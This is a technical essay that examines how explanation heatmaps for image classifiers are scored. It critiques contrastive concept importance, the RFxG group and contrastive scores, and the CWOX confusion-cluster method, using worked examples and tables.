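With the foxhound as the foil, the margin falls from 1 to 0, so $\Delta_{\text{fine}}$ is 1. The log-odds of "dog" (beagle and foxhound against tabby and bus) fall from 3.30 to 0.87, so $\Delta_{\text{group}}$ is 2.42. The specificity is $1/(1+2.42)$, or 0.29. The same calculation for the other foils, and for "animal" as the broader group, gives:

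| Foil | Specificity against "dog" | Specificity against "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| English foxhound | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Tabby | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| School bus | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The published sweep shows the same pattern. For beagle against foxhound, specificity is low when the comparison group is "dog" or "carnivore". It tends to rise as the comparison group gets broader and as the foil gets more distant. The developers summarise the trend with Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that equals 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step. The values are consistently positive across the target classes. The developers interpret this as evidence that the method captures semantically meaningful behaviour of the model.

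### Whether any two concepts would do

The invented example removed the same two concepts whether the foil was the foxhound, the tabby or the bus. The scores still rose down both columns and across every row, so Kendall's $\tau$ would be 1 in each direction.

The rise down the columns follows from the definition. If removing some concepts changes the target's logit by $\delta_a$ and the foil's by $\delta_b$, then

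$$\Delta_{\text{fine}}=|\delta_a-\delta_b| .$$

A foxhound loses much of the same evidence as a beagle, so the two changes largely cancel. A school bus loses almost nothing, so the margin reflects the full change in the beagle's logit. The group effect doesn't depend on the foil as long as the same concepts are removed. Specificity therefore rises with the distance of the foil for nearly any concepts that support the target, provided that near classes share more evidence than distant ones. They generally will in a network that has learned to recognise dogs. The small rise across the rows in the example has a similar cause. The tabby barely changes, which helps keep up the total for "animal" while the total for "dog" falls.

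The real method chooses new concepts for each foil, and the sweep should test that choice. But a very good choice would weaken the trend of specificity rising from near foils to distant ones. With a foxhound as the foil, the ideal concepts would raise "beagle" without raising "foxhound", giving high specificity even for this close pair. A steep rise could mean that the method failed to find such concepts for near foils, where they were most needed. It could also mean that none of the ten beagle concepts separates the two breeds, in which case no ranking of them could have helped.

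The published sweep has no random-concept baseline, so we can't tell how much of the trend comes from the ranking. A mechanical effect would appear for every target, so getting twelve positive results out of twelve doesn't rule it out, even though that would be very unlikely by chance.

A suitable baseline would take little compute, because ten concepts form only 45 pairs. One could remove each pair in turn and see where the top-ranked pair falls among the 45 specificity scores. A fair comparison should also include pairs that change the target's logit by about the same amount, because a pair with a weak effect on every class can get an erratic ratio.

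Removing random directions from the network's internal activity, instead of other concepts from the same set, would be a much easier comparison and would make the method look far too good. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the expected squared overlap between a random direction and any fixed one is $1/d$, so in a large network a random direction usually has almost no effect. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of language models, concept directions suppressed the separation being measured at about 2,550 times the median rate of random ones. The study does not treat this ratio as an effect size because the baseline mostly reflects the number of dimensions.

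*TraCE* (2026) applies this harder kind of control to video classifiers, in a test where the direction of movement matters. It compares the effects of removing equal numbers of concepts that fit the correct direction, concepts that fit the opposite direction, and concepts drawn at random from all those that don't fit the correct direction. On one dataset, removing the fitting concepts cut accuracy by 24.2 percentage points and turned 30.1% of correct predictions into errors. Neither of the other removals reduced accuracy, and each turned fewer than 4% of correct predictions into errors. These results show that it mattered which concepts were removed, which the WordNet sweep can't yet show.

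Concept research has had trouble with baselines. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a popular way to test a network's sensitivity to a concept. Because a meaningless concept could also produce a high score, it repeated the analysis, typically 500 times with different random examples, and applied a t-test to the results. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) later found that this t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts it considered. A permutation test, which shuffles the examples' labels to estimate what scores arise by chance, had a rate of 0%.

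In the WordNet sweep, the 45-pair comparison would be most informative for beagle and foxhound. Almost any concepts that support "beagle" will move the margin when the foil is a school bus, so that case barely tests the ranking. With a foxhound as the foil, most pairs should do poorly, and a ranking that reliably picked out one of the few good ones would be working as claimed.

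## Scoring explanations of class groups and of contrasts between classes

Elisha and colleagues use masking to score heatmaps that explain class groups and contrasts between classes. They posted their framework, RFxG ("reference frame × granularity"), in November 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

Reference frame is the choice between explaining a prediction on its own, which they call pointwise, and explaining it against an alternative, which is contrastive. Granularity is the choice between a single class and a group of related classes. The two can mix, as when someone wants to know why the classifier chose one class over the rest of its group. Ordinary deletion covers only the pointwise question about a single class ("why sports car?"). RFxG adds a score for each of four others:

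| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) |
| Why car? | Pointwise Group Score (PGS) |
| Why car and not truck? | Contrastive Group Score (CGS) |

This is a sensible response to a problem with the trajectory test of Ghidini and colleagues, which always gives the best score to the map that moves the label furthest through WordNet. If a map is meant to explain why the classifier sees a cat in a photograph of a tabby, masking the photograph until the label becomes "school bus" is a success. But if it is meant to explain why the classifier chose "tabby" over other cats, the masked image should still look like a cat, and "Siamese" is a better result than "school bus".

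### Building the groups

Elisha and colleagues build the groups from WordNet. For each ImageNet class, they look for a broader concept with at least five ImageNet classes below it. The class joins that concept's group if there is one. Otherwise, they merge the class with neighbouring groups until the total reaches five. The merged group is named after the broader concept its members share, or, if there is no unique one, by stringing together the names of the contributing groups.

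Their "car" group has ten members: sports car, racer, Model T, minivan, limousine, jeep, convertible, cab, beach wagon and ambulance. The five domestic cats in ImageNet would barely qualify as a group.

RFxG uses only membership in these groups, so it avoids the uneven distances that Wu-Palmer similarity gives to cars and cats. But membership is all or nothing, so a jeep counts as a car and a pickup does not, however similar the two look in a photograph. The rule also doesn't always determine a single group, because a husky sits below several WordNet concepts that each cover five or more classes. The questions "why dog?" and "why working dog?" use different groups, and a husky photograph could get quite different scores for them. A user might well ask "why car?", but is unlikely to ask about a category created only by merging two small groups to reach five classes.

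### Maps for sums and differences

Most explanation methods start from the score of one class. To make a map for the other questions, Elisha and colleagues keep the method and change the starting quantity. With $f_c$ for the score of class $c$, the four quantities are

$$f_A-f_B,\qquad f_A-\sum_{c\in G}f_c,\qquad \sum_{c\in G}f_c,\qquad \sum_{c\in G_A}f_c-\sum_{c\in G_B}f_c .$$

The four cases are a class against a class, a class against a group, a group alone, and a group against a group. Ghidini and colleagues proposed the same sum over a group in 2019, using a multi-hot vector, and it is run here for the first time.

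The appendix derives the Grad-CAM map for a contrast between two classes. The derivation starts from the difference between their logits and omits the final ReLU, because negative values are informative in a contrast. For sports car against convertible, the result is the sports car map minus the convertible map, both without the ReLU.

Summing logits distorts a contrast when one side has more classes than the other. Suppose a low roofline adds 3 to the sports car logit and 0.5 to the logit of each of the nine other cars. The roofline is evidence for "sports car", since it raises that logit six times as much as any other. But in $f_A-\sum_{c}f_c$ it contributes $3-9\times0.5=-1.5$, so the map marks it as evidence against "sports car" and ranks it below a patch of empty road that affects no logit and contributes 0. Averaging the nine logits instead of summing them would give the roofline $3-0.5=2.5$,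 correctly marking it as evidence for "sports car".

Comparing one group with another has the same problem if the groups differ in size. Wheels that add 1 to every vehicle class's logit would count as evidence for ten car classes over five truck classes, with a net contribution of 5. Starting from summed probabilities would avoid most of this, and the paper defines $f_c$ as a probability when it introduces the scores. But the Grad-CAM example in the appendix uses logits, and the general recipe is stated only in terms of scores.

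### The four formulas

All four scores use the same masking run. Elisha and colleagues black out the top 10% of pixels in the map, then 20%, and so on to 90%. $x_\alpha$ is the photograph with the top fraction $\alpha$ blacked out, and $f_c(x)$ is now the softmax probability of class $c$. $A$ is the predicted class, and $B$ is the highest-scoring other class in the same group. Higher is better for every score.

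CCS is the area under the gap between the two classes:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big].$$

Older contrastive scores multiply the two probabilities. Elisha and colleagues prefer subtraction because the product can be misleadingly small when $B$ starts with a low probability.

CGC averages two things: how much the other members of the group gain, and how much the predicted class loses. $G_A$ leaves out $A$ itself here:

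$$\mathrm{CGC}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x_\alpha)-f_k(x)\big)+f_A(x)-f_A(x_\alpha)\Big)\Big].$$

PGS is the average loss over all classes in the group, including $A$:

$$\mathrm{PGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\Big].$$

CGS averages the loss of one group with the gain of another:

$$\mathrm{CGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{1}{|G_A|}\sum_{k\in G_A}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)+\tfrac{1}{|G_B|}\sum_{j\in G_B}\big(f_j(x_\alpha)-f_j(x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

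The paper gives no rule for choosing the opposing group $G_B$. For a photograph of a car, trucks would be a much harder contrast than mushrooms.

PGS and CGC do separate the two tabby maps that got identical deletion scores. Say the intact photograph has probabilities of 0.90 for tabby, 0.05 for Siamese and zero for the three other cats. At 40% masking, both maps leave tabby at 0.20, but one moves the probability to Siamese and the other moves it to bus:

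| Map | Tabby | Siamese | Bus | PGS at this step | CGC at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to Siamese | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.431 |
| Leads to bus | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.148 | 0.345 |

PGS gives a higher score to the map whose highlighted pixels, when deleted, remove the evidence for cats of any kind, while CGC gives a higher score to the map whose deletion changes the prediction from tabby to another cat. Each ranking is right for the question its score addresses, and no single deletion or trajectory score could produce both.

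But the gap in CGC is small, and it shrinks as groups grow. This is because CGC counts the predicted class's loss in full while averaging the gains of its relatives. If the tabby had a hundred relatives instead of four, the same probabilities would give CGC scores of 0.353 and 0.350. If ImageNet's hundred-odd dog breeds all form one group, CGC for a husky is close to half of an ordinary deletion drop and barely depends on where the lost probability went.

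### One photograph, start to finish

This invented example uses a sports car photograph, the ten-class car group and a group of five truck classes. To keep it short, it uses the same saliency map for both scores and masks the image in steps of 20%.

| Pixels masked | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability, cars | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
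| Loss for cars | | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Total probability, trucks | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Gain for trucks | | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The individual classes don't matter for PGS or CGS, because the average loss in a group is just its total loss divided by its size. Take the area as the average height of the curve between 10% and 90%. For the cars' total loss that is

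$$\frac{0.05+0.40+0.60+0.70+0.45}{4}=0.55,$$

with half weight for the two end points. The trucks' total gain comes to 0.14 in the same way. Then

$$\mathrm{PGS}=\frac{0.55}{10}=0.055,\qquad \mathrm{CGS}=\frac12\Big(\frac{0.55}{10}+\frac{0.14}{5}\Big)=0.0415.$$

The map in this example is quite good. It removes more than half of the cars' probability on average, but its PGS is only 0.055. If WordNet listed five kinds of car instead of ten, with the same totals, the PGS would double to 0.11 for the same map and photograph. The score therefore depends partly on how finely WordNet divides cars.

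### Ten pairings of method and architecture

Elisha and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base, and two transformers, ViT-Base and ViT-Small. They ran five explanation methods on each kind of network, and the paper counts these ten pairings as ten methods. Grad-CAM and the best-scoring method, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), have versions for both kinds of network.

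Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, introduced IIA as a generalisation of Integrated Gradients. Besides fading the photograph in from black, IIA fades in the network's internal activity, once for every step of the photograph. In its simplest form for a convolutional network, let $u$ be the last layer's activity for a photograph at brightness $a_0$, let $r$ hold the lowest value in each channel, and let $v=r+a_1(u-r)$ be the faded-in version. The map is

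$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 (u-r)\circ v\circ\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial v}\;da_1\,da_0,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies element by element. Averaging over the channels gives a coarse grid, which the method then enlarges to the size of the photograph. With ten steps for each integral, that takes 100 combinations. A version called IIA3 adds a third integral over the layer below and takes 1,000.

The photographs came from the validation sets of ImageNet and two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and PASCAL VOC. All the classifiers predict ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Elisha and colleagues used ViT-Base's top prediction as the correct label for COCO and VOC photographs. They dropped VOC photographs of horses, cows, potted plants and people, which have no matching ImageNet class.

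These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how the class score changes when that map masks the photograph. The last column gives the ordinary deletion score, where lower is better.

| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.42 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.51 | 14.73 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.66 | 14.59 |
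| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.90 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.53 | 18.45 |

Elisha and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. They think IIA leads because it uses several layers and so captures both fine and broad evidence.

The four new scores give 48 rankings of the five methods across four networks and three datasets. Within each architecture, these rankings are identical except that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM swap places in the PGS ranking for ConvNeXt on COCO. Plain deletion gives the usual order for convolutional networks, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped.

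The argument for RFxG is that the questions differ, and that a saliency map suited to one may be useless for another. If a score for "why car?" and a score for "why sports car and not convertible?" always favor the same method, a user needs only one of them to choose a method. This agreement could still be good news, since a method that finds the right pixels should do well on any question.

The scores are also surprisingly close across datasets. IIA's CCS on ResNet-50 is 25.07 on ImageNet, 24.98 on COCO and 25.45 on VOC. This is surprising because all four scores depend on the classifier's confidence before masking, and an ImageNet classifier would presumably be less confident about a cluttered street scene than about a centred photograph of one object.

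### Scores above the ceiling

The scale of the table's values is hard to reconcile with the formulas. The following inference is based on the formulas as printed, and the code may compute something different.

The probabilities of a group's classes sum to at most 1, so their average loss per class cannot exceed one divided by the number of classes. Every group has at least five classes, so PGS cannot exceed 0.20, or 0.10 for the ten-class car group. CGS also cannot exceed 0.20 when both groups have five classes.

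The table's deletion scores are evidently in hundredths, since Grad-CAM's 14.73 is close to the 0.1232 that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for the same method, network and dataset. The highest possible PGS in hundredths is 20, but the table lists 46.17 for IIA and 27.64 even for Integrated Gradients, which ranks last.

The simplest of several possible explanations for this is that the code adds up the losses in a group without dividing by the group's size. PGS would then be the group's loss of total probability, and 46 points is a believable average. It would also no longer depend on group size, which would make it the better score. This explanation fits the CGS results less well. IIA's 36.42 would require one group's loss and the other's gain to total about 73 points. If the first group loses 46, the second has to gain 27, which is a lot for one opposing group to gain as the photograph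 goes black.

Alternatively, the code might measure each class's loss relative to its own intact probability. A cab that falls from 0.002 to 0.001 would then count as a 50% loss, the same as a sports car that falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the score would mostly reflect classes to which the network gave almost no probability. Or the code might add up the nine masking steps instead of averaging them, in which case PGS would be about 5 points per step, well under the ceiling. The *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) describe the group's earlier masking tests as an area over the range from 10% to 90%, which leaves the scaling unclear. Not dividing that area by the width of the range would lower the ceiling further, to 16.

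With the printed formula, an average score over photographs depends mostly on the photographs whose class groups are small. For example, if all the dog breeds form one group, a perfect saliency map for a photograph of a husky scores below 0.01 on "why dog?", while a mediocre map for a tabby can score 0.10 on "why cat?".

### A mask that removes nothing

CCS has a different problem. It can reward a map for ranking empty background first. $A$ is the predicted class, so the gap $f_A-f_B$ starts out positive, and high values count as good. For the tabby photograph, the gap starts at $0.90-0.05=0.85$. A mask that removed nothing would keep it there for the whole run and score 0.85. Real masks have to black out something, but the gap stays close to 0.85 while they black out only empty background.

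A mask that changes nothing would beat the reported scores if the network is confident enough. The runner-up class can have a probability of at most $1-f_A$, so the gap between it and the predicted class is at least $2f_A-1$. If the network's average confidence equals the 76.68% accuracy of Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50, the average gap is at least 0.53, and the do-nothing mask would score at least 53, compared with 25 for IIA. The gap could be smaller for the network in the RFxG experiment, because some training recipes produce networks much less confident than they are accurate, but it would have to fall by about half before IIA matched the do-nothing mask. Running the network once on each unmasked photograph would measure the gap.

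CCS still has some logic on this reading. The formula uses a map that explains "why $B$ rather than $A$", so the mask removes the evidence for the convertible and should leave the sports car ranked above it. A high score then means that the mask did little harm to the sports car prediction. This makes CCS closer to the familiar test of removing the least important pixels first than to a test of what separates two classes. A map could also score well by marking pixels that neither class depends on.

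The formula may have $A$ and $B$ the wrong way round, however. Elisha and colleagues describe the map as explaining why $B$ is predicted over $A$, which would make $B$ the predicted class in this one formula, but everywhere else the predicted class is $A$. With the roles swapped, CCS would start at −0.85 for the tabby and rise as masking let the Siamese overtake it. That is a much better test, and a mask that does nothing would score very badly on it. But IIA's 25.07 would then mean that the runner-up leads by an average of 25 points over the whole run, including the early steps, when it usually trails, and the late ones, when most of the photograph is black. A lead that large across all of ImageNet seems unlikely. The second species did overtake the first when Eriksson and colleagues blurred bird photographs with contrastive maps, but they had selected photographs on which it was already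 a serious rival.

Subtracting the starting gap would remove the ambiguity. The score would then be the change that masking causes, as in the other three formulas, and a mask that removes nothing would score zero.

### Are groups easier to explain than classes?

PGS and CGS are higher than CCS and CGC for nearly every method and network. Elisha and colleagues think this suggests that faithful explanations are easier to produce for groups than for single classes, and that separating a class from its own group is hardest because sibling classes share so many features. CCS is also higher than CGC, which suggests to them that a class is easier to separate from one other class than from a whole group.

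These may all be true, but the four scores have different ranges, so comparing their sizes cannot show it:

| Score | Highest possible value, group of five | IIA, ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CGC | 0.625 | 0.05 |
| PGS | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| CGS | 0.20 | 0.36 |

CGC reaches its maximum if the predicted class's probability falls from 1 to 0 and all of it goes to the four other members. By the printed formulas, the two group scores, PGS and CGS, have the lowest maximums, yet their reported values are the highest. Whatever in the code raises them above their maximums could also explain why they are higher than CCS and CGC.

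CCS also measures a level, while CGC measures a change, so a large initial gap between the classifier's top two classes raises CCS regardless of the map. CCS could therefore exceed CGC even if separating a sports car from a convertible were just as hard as separating it from nine other cars.

The way the maps were built may also contribute to the low CGC values. If the method starts from the predicted class's logit minus the sum of nine others, most car-like evidence ends up at the bottom of the ranking, as the roofline did. The mask then blacks out road and sky first and reaches the car late, so the probability of the sports car class drops little and CGC stays low. A hard question would produce the same low values. Remaking the maps with the average of the nine logits instead of their sum would show how much of the difficulty comes from the question itself.

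A fair comparison between questions requires knowing what a useless map, such as one made for another photograph, scores on each. The RFxG tables don't include this baseline. If IIA scored 46 on PGS and 5 on CGC, and the useless map scored 40 and 1, the natural conclusion would be the opposite of the published one.

### The winning method and its authors

Three of the four people behind RFxG (Barkan, Elisha and Koenigstein) also developed IIA, though that doesn't make the result wrong. Barkan and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that IIA led on deletion, insertion and six other tests. In checks of a different kind, reported in that paper's supplement, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. IIA's maps stopped resembling the originals, as they should if the maps depend on what the network has learned.

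People know the settings of their own method better than those of its competitors, and some comparisons in RFxG also use different procedures for different methods. For convolutional networks, RFxG computes Grad-CAM's contrastive maps with the procedure of Wang and Wang, which subtracts a weighted mixture of other classes. For methods without a contrastive version, it uses the difference between two class scores. Part of any difference in CCS could therefore come from the choice of contrast, and it would be easy to use the same contrast for every method.

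The result for Integrated Gradients is puzzling. Both papers ran deletion on ImageNet with ConvNeXt-Base, blacking out pixels in steps of 10%, and these are the scores for the predicted class:

| Method | 2023 | RFxG |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 11.29 | 11.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 13.43 | 14.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.36 | 18.64 |

Integrated Gradients is ahead of Grad-CAM in the 2023 results but far behind it in RFxG. Different network weights or a different number of integration steps might explain the reversal. The IIA versions may also differ, since the 2023 row uses three integrals and RFxG doesn't specify a version, but this wouldn't affect the scores of Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM.

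It is also unclear why Integrated Gradients came last. Elisha and colleagues write that it makes coarse, diffuse maps and cite the IIA paper, but in that paper Barkan and colleagues described its maps as granular and sparse. They thought this helped on deletion and hurt on other tests, which fits what *Making Sense of Dependence* found about sharp maps.

The fineness of a map can affect its scores. On ResNet-101, Barkan and colleagues tried a variant of IIA that integrates over the layer below the last one, where the grid is 14 × 14 instead of 7 × 7. Its deletion score was better than that of the last-layer version (10.32 against 12.82), but its insertion score was worse (46.82 against 48.05). They concluded that the finer grid scores better on deletion because its mask covers a more concentrated set of pixels.

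Elisha and colleagues also use IIA's success to argue for their scores. IIA ranks only third on CDROP, an older contrastive score. They find this inconsistent with how focused and contrastive IIA's maps look, and count it as a reason to replace CDROP. The argument is weak because it assumes IIA is good, which the scores are supposed to establish. It also relies on how the maps look to a person, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

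### Other fills, and what the scores are for

To address the objection that black masks produce unnatural images, Elisha and colleagues repeated the evaluation with other fills, including Gaussian blur, uniform noise and one that preserves texture. They report similar results on all four scores but give no figures. This is a strong claim, because changing the fill has reordered explanation methods in several other experiments, and a table of the rankings under each fill would be worth publishing. Agreement between fills would make it less likely that IIA ranks first only because the masks are black. It would not address the ceilings or the starting gap, which are the same for every fill.

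They also present the four scores as a complement to standard ones, which is a reasonable way to use them. Someone who wants to know why a classifier answered "car" can use the fall in the total probability of all cars to learn something that deletion cannot show. Computing this fall takes no more runs of the classifier than deletion does.

Most of the fixes are small. PGS and CGS could use total probabilities instead of averages, which would put groups of different sizes on the same scale. CGC could also add up the gains of the other group members instead of averaging them. This would change the scores of the two tabby maps from 0.431 and 0.345 to 0.675 and 0.33, widening the difference between them. Another option is to use log-odds, as contrastive concept importance does for its group margin. Log-odds would also reflect changes in groups whose probability is already close to 0 or 1.

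## Using the model's own confusions in place of WordNet

WordNet sorts things by what they are, while a classifier may sort them by how they look or where people photograph them. Where the two differ, hierarchy-based scores go wrong. The trajectory test measures drift along routes that the model doesn't follow, and the groups that Elisha and colleagues built from WordNet may leave out the class that the model nearly predicted. One solution is to identify which classes the model confuses and build the groups from those.

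### How far meaning and appearance agree

Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, compared the two on an early version of ImageNet with 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories. They described each image with 960 numbers that record the strength of edges of various sizes and directions in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. For distance in WordNet they used a formula that counts images instead of steps:

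$$D(S,T)=2\log p(\text{shared ancestor})-\log p(S)-\log p(T),$$

where $p$ is the share of all images that fall under a category. Two small categories are far apart if their lowest shared ancestor covers nearly everything.

Visual distance grew with semantic distance on average, which supports using WordNet as a yardstick, but individual pairs of categories can differ widely from the average. The growth also depended partly on backgrounds. When Deselaers and Ferrari cropped the images to the objects, visual distance rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so that beyond a certain point all categories looked about equally different. A trajectory that ends at a very distant label therefore earns a better score than one that ends at a fairly distant label, even though the two objects may look equally unlike the original.

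They also looked for the most typical image in each category. This worked well for specific natural categories, such as rift valleys. It worked worst for man-made objects that people define by their function, and grates came last because they can be fitted over almost anything.

These image descriptions predate modern neural networks. *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) compared how often five trained networks confused two CIFAR-100 classes with how close the classes are in WordNet, and reports a rank correlation of 0.39. Some of this is trivial, because the calculation also pairs each class with itself, and knowing only whether two classes are identical gives 0.21. WordNet helps predict which classes a network will confuse, but a score that relies on it for single photographs needs a much closer match.

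The class "forest" was in every one of the pairs on which WordNet and visual similarity disagreed most. WordNet puts forests far from any animal, but photographs of the animals in these pairs usually have something like a forest in the background.

### Rearranging WordNet by hand

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, ran into the same problem while building a different kind of test. They wanted to know whether a network that had learned "dog" from poodles and terriers would recognise a Dalmatian as a dog, so they needed broad classes whose members look alike. They found WordNet's intermediate nodes unsuitable for three reasons:

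- Some nodes are too abstract. An umbrella and a roof are both "coverings".
- The level of detail varies. The part of WordNet below "dog" is 25 times larger than the part below "cat".
- A node can have several parents, so broad classes overlap. In an earlier automatic grouping, "covering" and "commodity" had 49 ImageNet classes in common.

They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted nodes that didn't describe appearance, moved others so that categories of similar breadth, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", were at the same level, and gave every node a single parent. They dropped a few ImageNet classes that didn't fit anywhere.

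To check the result, they showed crowd workers 20 photographs from each of two unnamed groups and asked them to sort 12 new ones. On all four tasks, the workers were more accurate with the rearranged groups than with groups taken from WordNet. The comparison is a little loose because the WordNet groupings had a different number of groups from the rearranged ones (36 against 13 in one case).

The edited tree could easily replace WordNet in the trajectory test or in the group scores of Elisha and colleagues. Editing takes human labour in proportion to the number of classes, which is far less than outlining objects in every photograph. But the tree still reflects which classes look alike to people, and these may differ from the classes a network treats as similar.

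### A screwdriver, a syringe and a school bus

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of a model's confusion between classes. GoogleNet, an older convolutional network, was run on two photographs of screwdrivers. It gave the first a probability of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe", and the second 0.50 for "syringe" and 0.38 for "screwdriver". The confusion is understandable, since both objects have a thin metal shaft and a thicker plastic end.

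WordNet places a screwdriver under hand tool, tool and implement, and a syringe under medical instrument, instrument and device. The two chains meet at instrumentality, which has depth 6, and both objects have depth 10. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is

$$\frac{2\times 6}{10+10}=0.60.$$

A school bus also has depth 10, and its chain also meets the screwdriver's at instrumentality, so its similarity to a screwdriver is 0.60 too. By this measure, mistaking a screwdriver for a syringe is as bad as mistaking it for a school bus.

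Suppose masking a few pixels in the first photograph changes the label to "syringe". That class was only 0.11 behind before the masking, so a small change was enough, but the trajectory test records a jump of 0.40, as if the map had covered all the evidence for anything resembling a screwdriver. The contrastive score of Elisha and colleagues would probably exclude "syringe", because it takes the alternative class from the same WordNet group.

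The rearranged hierarchy helps only partly. Santurkar and colleagues put both objects under "instrument" at its coarsest level, but they also put the accordion and the parking meter there.

### Grouping labels that appear together

Xie and colleagues take their groups from the classifier instead. Their method, contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), explains all of a network's leading guesses for a photograph, not just the top one. It first has to work out which guesses compete with one another:

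1. Run the classifier on the training photographs and write down the top few labels for each.
2. Treat each list of labels as a short document, and look for labels that tend to occur in the same documents.
3. Arrange the labels in a tree according to these patterns.

The third step uses hierarchical latent tree analysis, a technique for finding topics in text. It adds hidden variables to account for labels that appear together. For example, one hidden variable might link "hare" and "wood rabbit", because a network that gives one a high probability often does the same for the other. Further hidden variables link the first ones, and so on up to the top of the tree. The algorithm searches for a tree that fits the documents well without using too many variables.

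To explain a new photograph, CWOX keeps only the part of the tree that contains the network's top labels and cuts it at the lowest level of hidden variables. The resulting sets are called confusion clusters. For one photograph of musical instruments, ResNet-50 gave these probabilities:

| Label | Cello | Acoustic guitar | Banjo | Violin | Electric guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.839 | 0.081 | 0.036 | 0.021 | 0.008 |

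The tree separates "cello" and "violin" from the three plucked instruments. This matches the photograph, where "cello" and "violin" are alternative labels for the instrument on the right and the other three are alternative labels for the one on the left.

### Explaining in two stages

CWOX then makes heatmaps in two stages, using any ordinary explanation method. It treats a cluster as a single class. The cluster's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, and its logit is the same log-sum-exp that contrastive concept importance used for groups three years later. Let $H_{C_i}$ be the ordinary map for cluster $C_i$, and $H_{\text{others}}$ the map for all the other clusters together. The first stage computes

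$$\hat H_{C_i}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big[H_{C_i}-H_{\text{others}}\big],$$

which marks the evidence for "cello or violin" against the plucked instruments. This mostly amounts to finding the right object.

The second stage compares labels within a cluster. It subtracts the map for "violin" from the map for "cello", keeps the positive part and discards everything outside the area found in the first stage. In the example, the lower body of the instrument supports "cello" and the middle of the strings supports "violin". Contrasting "cello" with all four other labels at once would mix differences between clusters with differences within a cluster, and a pixel might score highly only because it isn't part of a guitar.

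### Two scores for contrastive maps

Xie and colleagues needed a way to score such maps, so they adapted deletion. For a class $c$ and its rivals $C'$, they track

$$s(r)=P_c\,(1-P_{C'})$$

after masking the top $r-1$ pixels. A good map should lower the probability of the class and raise that of its rivals, and both changes reduce $s$.

They mask only pixels whose importance is at least half of the map's maximum. One reason is that their maps contain many zeros, and there is no sensible order in which to mask those. If $n_\delta$ pixels pass the threshold and the image has $n$ pixels in total, the contrastive area under the curve is

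$$\mathrm{CAUC}=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n_\delta}s(r),$$

and low is good. When comparing several maps, Xie and colleagues use the smallest $n_\delta$ for all of them. That leaves out some of the important pixels in the larger maps, so they add a second score, the weighted drop:

$$\mathrm{CDROP}=\frac{s(1)-s(n_\delta+1)}{\log_2\!\big(1+\max(n_\delta,\tau)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here, a higher score is better. The score is the total fall in $s$ divided by a penalty that begins once a map marks more than $\tau$ pixels, with $\tau$ set at 5% of the image.

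The cello map shows how much the penalty matters. The pixel counts and both scores below are from the paper. The other two columns follow from them if the image has the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

| Map for "cello" | Pixels masked | CAUC | Fall in $s$ | Penalty | CDROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 2,377 | 0.023 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| One-stage | 7,686 | 0.033 | 0.74 | 2.02 | 0.364 |
| Ordinary Grad-CAM | 12,402 | 0.033 | 0.79 | 2.57 | 0.309 |

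The ordinary map removes nearly all of the initial 0.82, and the two-stage map removes less than two thirds of it. The penalty nevertheless ranks the two-stage map higher. This is defensible because the ordinary map masks a quarter of the photograph to get its result. But Xie and colleagues justify the logarithm by citing a law of human perception and the concern that too many marked pixels would distract a user. These are reasons to prefer compact maps, but they don't suggest that such maps reflect the network more faithfully.

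The two-stage map scores better than the ordinary map on CAUC without any penalty. The comparison covers only the first 2,377 pixels, so a mask that changed nothing would score about 0.039. The ordinary map scores 0.033, a modest improvement, and the two-stage map scores 0.023, a considerable one.

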